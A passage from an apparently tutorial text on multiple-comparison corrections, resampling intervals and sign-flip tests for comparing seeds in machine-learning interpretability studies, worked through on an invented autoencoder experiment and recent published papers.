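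4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

In the invented study, the smallest p-value, 0.0003, is below 0.0125, and the second smallest, 0.015, is below 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The third, 0.037, is above 0.05/2, or 0.025, so the procedure stops with two significant metrics. The adjusted p-value for the description score is three times the raw one, or 0.046.

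The relaxed thresholds still keep the family-wise error rate at or below α. Just before the procedure first rejects a true null hypothesis, all m₀ true null hypotheses are still in the list, so the threshold for that rejection is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of them to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most m₀ × α/m₀, which is α. As with Bonferroni's rule, the tests can depend on each other in any way.

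Holm's thresholds are all at least α/m, so every result that passes Bonferroni's rule also passes Holm's. There is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for deciding which results are significant. Its remaining advantage is that it converts easily into confidence intervals.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli rules

Controlling the family-wise error rate is expensive in a large family. A researcher who tests 16,384 autoencoder features with Bonferroni's rule needs a p-value below about 0.000003 for each. If the aim is a list of features worth studying, a few false positives do little harm as long as they are a small share of the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule controls that share:

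1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × α/m.
3. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose a researcher calls every p-value up to some cutoff c significant. Each true null hypothesis has a probability of about c of passing, so the researcher should expect at most m × c false positives. If k results pass, the estimated share of false positives is m × c/k. The rule picks the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below α. (A full proof also has to deal with the fact that the cutoff depends on the same p-values.)

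In the invented study, the largest p-value, 0.83, is above its threshold of 0.05. The third-smallest, 0.037, is just below its threshold of 3 × 0.05/4, or 0.0375, so three metrics are significant. With the cutoff at that p-value, the team should expect at most 0.147 false positives, which is 4.9% of the three results.

Under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a p-value can miss its own threshold and still count as significant if a larger p-value meets its threshold. If all four p-values were 0.04, this rule would declare all four metrics significant, while Holm's rule would declare none significant.

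Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 proof requires independent p-values for the true null hypotheses. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that positive dependence is enough. Positive dependence roughly means that a low p-value on one test never makes low p-values on the others less likely. In the invented data, all six pairs of metrics are positively correlated (0.63 to 0.94), so the condition is plausible. However, the standard proof for correlated normal scores covers one-sided tests, and the team's tests are two-sided. The condition is less plausible for metrics that trade off against each other, such as sparsity and reconstruction.

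The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. It divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For four tests the divisor is 2.08, which lowers the thresholds to 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, and only probing accuracy passes. These thresholds are lower than Holm's at every step, even though Holm's rule gives the stronger guarantee. Benjamini–Yekutieli therefore has little use in a family this small. For 16,384 tests, the divisor is about 10.3.

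### What the team can claim

| Metric | Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Automated-description score | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| Loss recovered | 0.037 | 0.147 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| Disentanglement | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Significant metrics | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

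Without a correction, the team can say only that each of the three metrics would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. With the Bonferroni correction, it can claim an advantage on probing accuracy but must call the other three comparisons unresolved. Holm's method lets it claim an advantage on the description score as well. Teams that follow either method will make one or more false claims in at most 5% of their studies.

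The guarantee for the three metrics that pass the Benjamini–Hochberg rule is weaker and applies to the list as a whole. Averaged over many studies, at most 5% of the listed results will be false, but the team cannot conclude that the loss recovered result has at most a 5% chance of being false. Suppose B greatly improved two metrics and had no effect on the other two, and the tests were independent. Holm's rule would give at least one false positive in just under 5% of such studies, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule in about 7.4%.

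Small changes in the data would reverse the Holm result for the description score and the Benjamini–Hochberg result for loss recovered. If the difference for seed 2 had been 0.1 points lower on each metric, the raw p-values would have been 0.019 and 0.041, and both results would have changed. That shift is half the measurement noise in a single difference. Adding a fifth metric on which A and B did equally well would also have reversed both results.

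Probing accuracy, by contrast, would pass Bonferroni's rule even if its p-value were 38 times larger. The choice of correction doesn't matter when results are this clear. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes neural representations with simplices, shapes such as triangles that join related elements, and tests which candidates to include. For each of its eight data structures, four options, including no correction, gave the same simplices. The accepted and rejected candidates had p-values several orders of magnitude apart, and every cutoff fell in the gap between them. The paper then used Bonferroni's rule, the strictest option, for its other experiments.

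The invented team has no such gap for two of its metrics, so it needs to choose a correction method before it sees the p-values. Holm's rule is the best of the four methods for four planned claims about a training method. Under that rule, B would be better on probing accuracy and, by a narrow margin, on the description score.

### Intervals that match the tests

Bonferroni's rule also applies to confidence intervals. For four metrics, each interval has a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/4, or 98.75%. With 7 degrees of freedom, the multiplier for the standard error rises from 2.36 to 3.34, so every interval becomes about 41% wider.

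| Metric | Mean difference | Ordinary 95% interval | Bonferroni 98.75% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 1.0 | 0.64 to 1.36 | 0.49 to 1.51 |
| Automated-description score | 0.8 | 0.21 to 1.39 | −0.04 to 1.64 |
| Loss recovered | 1.0 | 0.08 to 1.92 | −0.3 to 2.3 |
| Disentanglement | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.57 | −0.68 to 0.78 |

By the union bound, all four wider intervals simultaneously contain their true values in at least 95% of studies, compared with at least 80% for the ordinary intervals.

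Papers often mark significance from corrected tests but print uncorrected confidence intervals beside the marks. In the invented study, loss recovered would have no star after Bonferroni correction, yet its uncorrected interval would exclude zero, so a reader who checks the interval would conclude that the difference is significant. Both calculations are correct, but the interval is calculated as if loss recovered were the only metric in the study.

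Holm's rule creates the opposite mismatch for the description score, which is significant at 0.046 even though its Bonferroni interval includes zero. Holm's rule has no equally simple intervals, because the threshold for each result depends on the other results. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* also doubts that false discovery rate control transfers sensibly to confidence sets. A team that uses Holm's rule to decide significance can still print Bonferroni intervals if the caption explains why the two may disagree.

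In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested how well language models predict people's answers to survey questions. They treat two models as different if the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero, and they widen that interval from 95% for one comparison to 97.5% for two and 98.3% for three. Their main graph, however, shows ordinary 95% intervals for each model's own score, so readers can't use it to check which models differ by this test.

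Wider intervals also need more computation when they come from resampling. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl report 500 resamples for their ordinary intervals. That number would leave about twelve resamples beyond each end of a 95% interval but only about four beyond each end of a 98.3% interval, so the wider interval's endpoints would be less stable.

Significance stars can also mix corrected and uncorrected results. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) gives a result a star only if it passes the Benjamini–Hochberg rule over 18 comparisons, but uses the unadjusted p-value to choose between one, two and three stars. The paper states this rule in its methods, but a reader who sees only the figure could easily take three stars to mean a corrected p-value below 0.0025.

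A related problem arises when a plan judges some claims by p-values and others by intervals, because Holm's rule can rank only the p-values. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, planned to apply Holm's rule to three hypotheses, but the registered criterion for one of them was an interval that excludes zero. The paper therefore corrects the other two tests and judges this hypothesis separately. If the separate interval has an ordinary 95% level, the chance of at least one false positive across the three hypotheses could be as high as 10%. The original analysis code left out Holm's correction. Applying it later changed none of the verdicts, and the paper reports the omission as a deviation from its plan.

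### Correlated and duplicate metrics

Bonferroni's rule remains valid when metrics are correlated, but it becomes stricter than necessary. If the four metrics were identical, any false positives would occur together. The chance of at least one would then be 1.25%, not 5%, and the team would have lost power for no benefit. EGAP simulated a less extreme case with 100 outcomes, each correlated with the others at 0.7. A threshold of 0.002, four times Bonferroni's 0.0005, was enough to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. Resampling methods can recover some of this power by using the correlations in the data.

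Duplicate metrics cause more trouble. Suppose the invented team adds a second description score, calculated with a very similar language model, and the two scores are nearly identical. The new score adds almost no evidence about B, but the fifth test lowers Bonferroni's threshold from 0.0125 to 0.01 and Holm's threshold for the original description score from 0.0167 to 0.0125. The original score's p-value of 0.015 is then no longer significant under Holm.

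Duplicating probing accuracy would not change the description score's threshold under Holm's rule, because both copies pass and leave the list. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, the extra copy makes it easier for other metrics to pass. Loss recovered moves from third of four to fourth of five, and its threshold rises from 0.0375 to 0.04. A team could exploit this by filling the family with metrics that are certain to pass. It should instead drop near-duplicates or average them into one score when it writes the plan.

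### Confirming a few claims or screening many features

Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. If the paper will state each significant result as a finding, every false positive becomes a false claim, so the team should control the family-wise error rate. If the tests produce a list of features, attention heads or layers for further study, controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense. EGAP describes this division as common in genetics, where researchers control the false discovery rate when exploring and the family-wise error rate when confirming results.

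The choice of method can make a large difference to how many results remain significant. In another EGAP simulation, with 50 tests of which half had a real effect, 25 results were significant without correction. Of these, 22 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, 11 under Holm and 8 under Bonferroni.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Holm's rule for its main claims. The paper tests a score meant to detect when a language model has reasoned through a problem without writing the reasoning down. The score was significant in seven of sixteen tests before correction and six after. The test that lost significance was a negative control, where the score should have found nothing, so the correction removed the one result that would have counted against the score. The paper notes, however, that a non-significant control does not establish equivalence.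 The four main results, on school arithmetic problems, all had adjusted p-values of 0.0025 or less.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which controls the false discovery rate. The paper tests whether attention patterns in models trained on gene activity in individual cells reveal which genes regulate others. Of the 95 tests it classes as confirmatory, 63 (66%) were significant after correction. If the 95 tests form one family, about three of those 63 could be false positives on average.

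Holm's rule would have been a better fit for tests described as confirmatory. The choice of correction makes no difference to the strongest results, some of which have p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰, but the weaker ones are better treated as candidates. The paper also lists an improvement from a technique called CSSI among its null findings because the adjusted p-value on real data was 0.053. That value is too close to the threshold to show that the technique has no effect.

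The Benjamini–Hochberg rule becomes less strict as more results are significant. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* also ran sets of 63 related tests, in which between 84.1% and 90.5% were significant without correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule left these percentages unchanged, while Holm's rule lowered them to between 65.1% and 84.1%. When 57 of 63 tests are significant, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is 57/63 × 0.05, or about 0.045, which is close to the uncorrected cutoff of 0.05.

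The Benjamini–Hochberg rule behaves more like Bonferroni's when few results are significant. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026), a study of patterns in gene activity, ran 400 tests to match its patterns to known biological processes. Three matches passed Bonferroni's rule, and Benjamini–Hochberg would have added only one more.

Screening studies often add other filters to the correction. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) tests 16,384 features to find those that are active more often in a target set of protein sequences than in another set. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, about 819 would pass by chance if none had a real association. The study applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a limit of 0.001 instead of 0.05. It then keeps features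 that differ enough between the two sets and are active in at least 5% of the target sequences, and ranks them by the size of the difference.

These filters are sensible, since a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. But the false discovery rate guarantee applies to the full list of significant features, not to a shorter list chosen from it. If the filters removed mostly true discoveries, the share of false ones would rise. With a limit of 0.001, that share could rise many times over and still be small, but with a limit of 0.05 it could not.

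Another difficulty is that autoencoder features depend on each other in complicated ways. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes using model-X knockoffs to control the false discovery rate instead. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy by a margin that the method sets from the data. The features can be correlated in any way, but the researcher must know their joint distribution or estimate it well. The paper's practical version generates the copies from a normal distribution, which is a questionable fit for features that are zero on most inputs.

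Controlling the false discovery rate limits errors only for the hypothesis tested, which in most screens is that a feature's activity is unrelated to the behaviour. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that the feature causes the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to select autoencoder features for several tasks. In one task, completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", 39 features passed. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

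Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, so it shows what can happen but not how often. In their broader results, across four pairs of language models and autoencoders, probes correctly predicted the direction of a single feature's effect in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients. A team that wants to make causal claims can build the list with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, choose a few features from it, and use fresh prompts to test the effect of removing them, applying Holm's correction for the number chosen.

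## Correcting with the bootstrap and with sign-flip tests

Bonferroni's and Holm's rules do not account for correlations among the four metrics. Resampling methods can, because they rebuild the whole table of results many times from the team's own data. The best known is the bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on data redrawn with replacement. To bootstrap B's mean advantage on loss recovered, the team draws eight seeds from its eight, with repeats allowed, averages their differences, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% percentile bootstrap interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages.

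A bootstrap interval measures the uncertainty of one result and does not by itself correct for multiple comparisons. Four separate 95% bootstrap intervals need widening just as four separate t intervals do. Resampling corrects for multiple tests only if the team applies each redraw to every result in the family at once and judges each result against the whole family.

### What to resample

Before that, the team has to decide what to redraw. The choice determines which population the interval is about.

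| What the team redraws | What it holds fixed | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The sixteen trained runs | These runs on new prompts |
| Seeds, keeping A's and B's runs together | The prompts | The two methods with new seeds, on these prompts |
| Seeds and prompts | Neither | The two methods with new seeds and new prompts |

For loss recovered, resampling only the prompts gives an interval of about 0.86 to 1.14 points, and resampling only the seeds gives about 0.3 to 1.7. The first interval is fine for someone who wants to use these sixteen autoencoders, but it is far too narrow for drawing conclusions about the training methods.

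*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* compares vision networks with recordings of brain activity. It computes confidence intervals by resampling the images 1,000 times while holding the participants and training seeds fixed, so the intervals cover new images but not new people or newly trained networks. For the human brain scans, the paper also runs a t-test across the eight participants, which identifies the same networks as better than the baseline and so extends the claim to new people. There is much less evidence about whether the results hold after retraining, because the main networks have three training seeds each and the larger architectures have only one.

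The third row of the table needs a bootstrap that redraws two things. Thibault Sellam, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues introduced one, the Multi-Bootstrap, in the paper that released the MultiBERTs, the 25 copies of BERT mentioned earlier. For a paired design like the invented study, it works as follows:

1. Draw eight seeds with replacement from the eight.
2. Draw as many prompts as the study has, also with replacement, and use the same draw for every seed.
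3. Average the difference between B and A over every combination of a drawn seed and a drawn prompt.
4. Repeat many times and take the interval from the resulting averages.

If A and B did not share seeds, the team would draw A's seeds and B's seeds separately in the first step.

Using one draw of prompts for all seeds is important, because prompts that happen to favour B do so for every seed. If the team drew prompts separately for each seed, lucky and unlucky draws would mostly cancel out, and the interval would be too narrow because it would leave out the uncertainty that the seeds share. The Multi-Bootstrap makes the interval slightly too wide, because the noise in individual measurements enters through both draws, but this hardly matters with many prompts per seed.

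The team should also resample related prompts as a group. For example, if several prompts come from one template, the team should resample templates and keep all the prompts from each one.

In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that leaving training seeds out of the bootstrap made the intervals about a fifth narrower, even though results varied less across seeds than across people. They trained models on sensor records from people's homes, some of them 2.7 years long, to test whether longer records make a model lose information about how a person's behaviour is changing. They used five training seeds, and each bootstrap resample drew both people (or households) and seeds. The standard deviations were 0.006 to 0.008 across seeds and 0.009 to 0.032 across people.

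Resampling seeds as well as households changed the conclusion for one comparison. In the household data, one version of the experiment gave a small gain of 0.0037 on the paper's measure of information. When Mahmood and colleagues averaged the five seeds first and resampled only households, the interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they also resampled seeds, the interval was more than twice as wide, from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, so they report no effect. Repeating the analysis with other settings for the step that reads information out of the model supports that decision, because the same comparison was significantly positive with some settings and significantly negative with others. Two larger effects stayed clearly below zero under the wider intervals.

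### Why the percentile bootstrap fails with few seeds

Redrawing five seeds is better than ignoring them, but the bootstrap still underestimates how much seeds vary. With three seeds, there are 27 ways to draw three with replacement, and one of them picks the lowest of the three differences every time. That draw makes up 3.7% of the bootstrap distribution, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs exactly from the lowest difference to the highest. If the differences come from a symmetric distribution, each has a 50% chance of lying above the true mean. All three lie above it in one study out of eight, and all three lie below it in another one out of eight. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

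With more seeds the problem shrinks slowly. It has two causes. The spread of the bootstrap averages corresponds to dividing the squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, which makes it too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The percentile method also cuts off the tails as if the team knew the true spread, so it corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.96 where the t interval uses 4.30 with three seeds and 2.36 with eight. A normal approximation gives the combined effect:

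width of bootstrap interval / width of t interval ≈ 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) / t multiplier

| Seeds | Bootstrap width as a share of the t interval | Actual coverage of a "95%" bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 8 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions of a study. The last column assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which makes the t interval exact.

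André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, studied coverage on real data, using 24 tasks and several ways of computing intervals. The number of test cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the performance metric and the averaging method. Averages that give every class equal weight needed more cases than averages that pool all cases. Test cases for already trained models correspond to prompts, so these results don't establish how many seeds a study needs. But they are a reason to check interval coverage at the prompt level too, especially when a metric averages over many small groups.

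In *Auditing Contextual Knowledge in Multimodal Inference*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained models on simulated medical data to test whether supplying background knowledge reduces prediction error. They used ten paired seeds and 50,000 bootstrap redraws. At the two largest training sizes, the bootstrap intervals narrowly excluded zero, in favour of background knowledge, but the t intervals for the same differences included zero, and sign-flip tests gave p-values of 0.102 and 0.090. Liu and Wang conclude that the apparent gains depend on the choice of interval. The table above suggests trusting the t intervals, since bootstrap intervals from ten seeds should be about 18% too narrow. More redraws would not have fixed this, because every redraw reuses the same ten differences.

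Undercoverage can also cancel a correction for multiple tests. Suppose the invented team widens its bootstrap intervals to 98.75%, the Bonferroni level for four metrics. The interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.4 points for the description score and from about 0.1 to 1.9 for loss recovered, so both would exclude zero. The 98.75% t intervals for both metrics include zero. With eight seeds, a nominal 98.75% bootstrap interval actually covers the true value about 95% of the time, so the widening only offsets the bootstrap's undercoverage and does not correct for the four tests.

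Another problem with bootstrap p-values is that the team could sometimes make them as small as it liked by adding redraws. A common version counts the redraws that land on the opposite side of zero from the observed result. On probing accuracy, all eight differences favour B, so every possible redraw does too, and the count is always zero. Counting the observed result as one of the redraws gives a one-sided p-value of 1/(R + 1), where R is the number of redraws. That is 0.001 with 999 redraws and 0.000001 with 999,999.

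In ordinary cases, the more likely problem is too few redraws. With 999 redraws, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.001. A Bonferroni correction over 16,384 autoencoder features requires a p-value below about 0.000003, so it would reject nothing. Any rejection would require at least 327,679 redraws.

For an average over a handful of seeds, the t interval on seed-level means is the better choice. The bootstrap is more useful when the team has many seeds, or when it needs an interval for a statistic that has no simple formula. (Statistics computed on pairs of runs need extra care, because a redraw can pair a run with itself.)

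### Sign-flip tests and what they assume

A sign-flip test doesn't have the bootstrap's coverage problem, because its p-value is exact for any number of seeds if its assumption holds. With eight seeds, the team can try all 256 patterns of plus and minus signs instead of sampling them at random.

Take loss recovered. The eight differences add up to 8.0. If all of them favoured B, they would add up to 9.4, and each difference that a pattern turns negative lowers the total by twice its size. A pattern therefore reaches 8.0 only if its negative differences add up to 0.7 or less. Eight patterns do so, including the observed one, and their mirror images are equally extreme in A's favour. The p-value is 16/256, or 0.0625. (Some of these totals equal 8.0 exactly, and a program that compares them without allowing for rounding error may miss them.)

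| Metric | Raw p-value, t-test | Patterns at least as extreme, out of 256 | Raw p-value, sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 0.0003 | 2 | 0.0078 |
| Automated-description score | 0.015 | 6 | 0.023 |
| Loss recovered | 0.037 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| Disentanglement | 0.83 | 222 | 0.87 |

Loss recovered is no longer significant, even before any correction.

In their own analysis, Liu and Wang state the assumptions behind the t-test and the sign-flip test. Both tests need independent seeds. The t-test also assumes approximate normality, while the sign-flip test assumes symmetry, meaning that a difference of +1.5 is as likely as one of −1.5 if the null hypothesis is true. Symmetry holds whenever the choice of method has no effect of any kind.

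The sign-flip test can give a false positive when the methods have the same average but behave differently. Suppose B beats A by 0.1 points on 90% of seeds and loses by 0.9 points on the other 10%, because its training occasionally goes wrong. The true mean difference is zero. But eight seeds have a 43% chance of including no bad run, in which case B scores higher on all eight and the test gives p = 0.0078. The t-test would also find a significant difference, because eight nearly equal differences have a tiny standard deviation. Correcting for multiple tests can't fix this, and only more seeds would reveal the bad runs. If either test is significant in a study with few seeds, the safest conclusion is that the methods differ in some way. Concluding that B has the higher average also requires assuming that the sample isn't missing rare failures.

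Sign-flip tests on few seeds also depend heavily on whether every seed shows a difference in the same direction. In a later experiment, Liu and Wang compared two ways of giving a model the same background knowledge, in 16 combinations of training size, network depth and training length. All 16 averages favoured the same approach, and five ordinary t intervals excluded zero. After Holm's correction of the sign-flip p-values, only one comparison remained significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.031. All ten seeds in that comparison favoured the same approach, so its raw p-value was the lowest possible with ten seeds.

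The published interval implies a t of about 4.0 for the surviving comparison. Another comparison had a t of about 5.3 but an adjusted sign-flip p-value of 0.059, apparently because one seed had a slight effect in the opposite direction. Holm's rule on t-tests would have given adjusted p-values of about 0.008 for that comparison and about 0.05 for the one that survived. Which result is strongest therefore depends on the test, which is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from the specific combination that passed.

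### The max-statistic method

Holm's rule works for sign-flip p-values as well as for t-test p-values. In the invented study it gives 0.031 for probing accuracy, 0.070 for the description score and 0.125 for loss recovered. Holm's rule allows for the worst possible dependence between the metrics, whereas the max-statistic method measures the dependence in the data. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young set out the max-statistic method in *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* (1993), and Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf showed in 2005 that its step-down version works under weaker conditions.

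With sign flips, the procedure is:

1. Calculate t for each of the four metrics and ignore its sign.
2. Choose a plus or minus for each seed and apply it to all four of that seed's differences. Recalculate the four t values and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this for all 256 patterns.
4. Take the metric with the largest observed t. Its adjusted p-value is the share of patterns whose recorded maximum is at least as large.
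5. Remove that metric and repeat the procedure with those that remain. If an adjusted p-value comes out lower than the one before it, raise it to match.

The second step preserves the correlation between metrics. On seed 2, for example, A beats B on loss recovered, disentanglement and the description score. When a pattern flips seed 2, all three differences change sign together, as they would if that seed's two autoencoders had swapped labels. If the team flipped the signs separately for each metric, the resampled metrics would be uncorrelated, and the correction would be about as strict as one for independent tests.

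False positives can occur only on metrics where B and A do not differ, so the method has to control the largest t among those metrics. At the step where it would first reject one of them, all of them are still in the family. The recorded maximum is then at least as large as the maximum over those metrics alone, so the p-value may be too high but not too low. The symmetry assumption becomes slightly stronger, because flipping the signs of a seed's differences on all of those metrics together must now give an equally likely result.

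For the invented study, the steps are:

| Metrics in the family | Largest observed t | Patterns that match or exceed it | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 6.51 (probing accuracy) | 2 | 0.0078 |
| Without probing accuracy | 3.18 (description score) | 14 | 0.055 |
| Loss recovered and disentanglement | 2.58 (loss recovered) | 22 | 0.086 |
| Disentanglement | 0.23 | 222 | 0.87 |

The adjusted p-value for probing accuracy equals its raw one, even with three other tests, because only the observed sign pattern and its mirror image produce a t as large as 6.51 on any metric. The closest is disentanglement, which reaches 5.70 in the pattern that gives all eight of its differences the same sign. If that value had been 6.6, two more patterns would have counted, and the adjusted p-value for probing would have doubled to 0.016. Holm's rule multiplies the raw p-value by four in either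 case, because its calculation doesn't include the t values that the other metrics could have produced.

This also means that the lowest possible p-value doesn't rise with the number of tests, as it does under Bonferroni's rule, so the minimum numbers of seeds given earlier don't apply. But that p-value is hard to reach in a large family. With thousands of features, almost every sign pattern will give all the differences on at least one feature the same sign, which makes the maximum large.

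For the description score, six patterns are at least as extreme on that score itself. Loss recovered has four patterns in which its own t reaches 3.18, and disentanglement has six. The description score and loss recovered share two patterns, so the total is 14 instead of 16. Under Holm's rule, the count would be three times six, or 18. The saving is small despite the correlation of 0.89 between the description score and loss recovered, because only a few patterns are this extreme. The result is still not quite significant, though it would have been with 12 patterns, which give a p-value of 0.047.

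The three methods give different adjusted p-values for the same data:

| Metric | t-tests with Holm | Sign flips with Holm | Sign flips with max-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.0078 |
| Automated-description score | 0.046 | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| Loss recovered | 0.073 | 0.125 | 0.086 |
| Disentanglement | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The description score passed Holm's rule with t-tests because its raw p-value was 0.015. The sign-flip test gives 0.023, which is too high to pass. The t-test's p-value is lower because it assumes the differences are normally distributed when calculating how rare a t of 3.18 should be. There is some reason to doubt that assumption here, because the differences seem to fall into two groups, as they do on loss recovered, with four between 1.2 and 1.8 and the other four between −0.2 and 0.4. A team that planned t-tests with Holm's rule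 should still report the corrected p-value of 0.046, but it should add that the result is not significant under a test that doesn't assume normality. B's advantage on probing accuracy is significant under all three methods.

The adjusted p-values also depend on the choice of statistic. If the team had recorded the largest mean difference instead of the largest t, loss recovered would have set the maximum most often, because its differences are the most spread out. Sixteen sign patterns give loss recovered a mean difference of at least 1.0 point, so the adjusted p-value for probing accuracy would have been 0.0625, and no metric would have been significant. The t statistic divides by the standard error, which puts the metrics on a common scale. This is even more important when one metric runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100.

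With more than about 20 seeds, going through every sign pattern is slow, so the team can draw patterns at random instead. The max-statistic method doesn't need hundreds of thousands of draws for a large family, because the team compares the adjusted p-values directly with 0.05. But random draws add noise. With 1,000 draws, an adjusted p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so the difference between 0.046 and 0.055 could come from the draws alone. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to about 0.002.

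### Simultaneous intervals

The same idea gives confidence intervals for a whole family. In each bootstrap redraw, the team subtracts each metric's observed mean from its redrawn mean, divides by the redrawn standard error, and records the largest absolute result across metrics. The multiplier c is the 95th percentile of these maxima, and each metric's interval is its observed mean plus or minus c standard errors. These intervals are called simultaneous because, in about 95% of studies, all of them should contain their true values.

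This method also fails with very few seeds. With three seeds, one redraw in nine picks the same seed three times, so its standard error is zero and we can't divide by it. Bonferroni t intervals are safer for small studies, though wider.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *CORTIVA*, report simultaneous intervals for a system that identifies which of 200 images a person is looking at from electrical activity recorded on the scalp. The system adds up scores from three components. To test each one, Wang and Chen removed it and retrained the system. They averaged the results over five training seeds for each participant, then compared them across the ten participants. Accuracy fell by 5.47 percentage points without one component and by 5.40 without another, and it fell for all ten participants in both cases. For the third component, the simultaneous interval for the change in accuracy includes zero.

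Redrawing only participants is reasonable here because leaving out the seeds makes little difference. Accuracy varied by 6.6 points between participants, but the average over participants varied by only 0.43 points between seeds. In the study by Mahmood and colleagues, the two sources of variation were much closer in size.

The intervals and the p-values in *CORTIVA* cover different families of comparisons. The intervals are simultaneous over the three comparisons within each metric. The sign-flip p-values are computed from all 1,024 sign patterns for ten participants and Holm-corrected over nine tests (three components on three metrics). An interval could therefore exclude zero while the corresponding test is not significant. This doesn't matter for the two large effects, because when all ten participants agree in sign, the raw p-value is 0.002, which stays below 0.02 even after multiplication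 by nine.

The bootstrap also gives a narrower interval in this study. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the full system's accuracy runs from 69.6% to 77.3%, while a t interval calculated from the published standard deviation would run from about 68.8% to 78.2%. The bootstrap interval is 82% as wide, as the approximation predicts for ten observations.

A simpler method is to widen each bootstrap interval separately. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, report 97.5% intervals for some comparisons and 98.75% intervals for others, which matches Bonferroni's rule for two and four tests. They use 12 matched seeds to set up simulations of agents choosing between two servers. The seeds don't involve any training, so the intervals describe particular language models in new simulations. In one comparison,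 telling the agents that a failed server might recover reduced missed deadlines by 29.2 percentage points, with an interval from 26.6 to 32.0. With 12 observations, a nominal 97.5% bootstrap interval has a true coverage of only about 94% or 95%. This lower coverage doesn't cast doubt on an effect this large, with all 12 seeds in agreement, but it would cast doubt on a result close to zero.

To check a set of simultaneous intervals, a reader needs to know which comparisons they cover together, which units the researchers resampled and how many there were, whether each resample applied to every comparison at once, and the standard error of each comparison. Dividing half an interval's width by the standard error gives its multiplier. With ten participants, the multiplier is 2.26 for an ordinary t interval and 2.93 for a Bonferroni interval covering three comparisons. The multiplier for a simultaneous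 interval should normally fall between these values. A simultaneous interval with a multiplier below 2.26 is narrower than an uncorrected t interval.

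## Comparing seeds with one another

Every test so far has started from a score for each run. Some interpretability results instead describe how alike two runs are, such as how many connections two circuits share, how many of one autoencoder's features have a counterpart in another, or how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. To find out whether method B learns the same features each time, the invented team would compare B's eight autoencoders two at a time.

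K runs form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so eight runs give 28 similarities. Seven numbers determine all 28 differences in score between seeds, but each similarity has to be measured separately, because the overlap between runs 1 and 3 can't be calculated from run 2's overlap with each of them. The 28 similarities still aren't independent, because each run appears in K − 1 pairs. If seed 5 trained badly and its autoencoder resembles none of the others, all seven similarities that involve it will be low.

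### The variance of an average similarity

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe this dependence with a simple model. The similarity between runs i and j is

x_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

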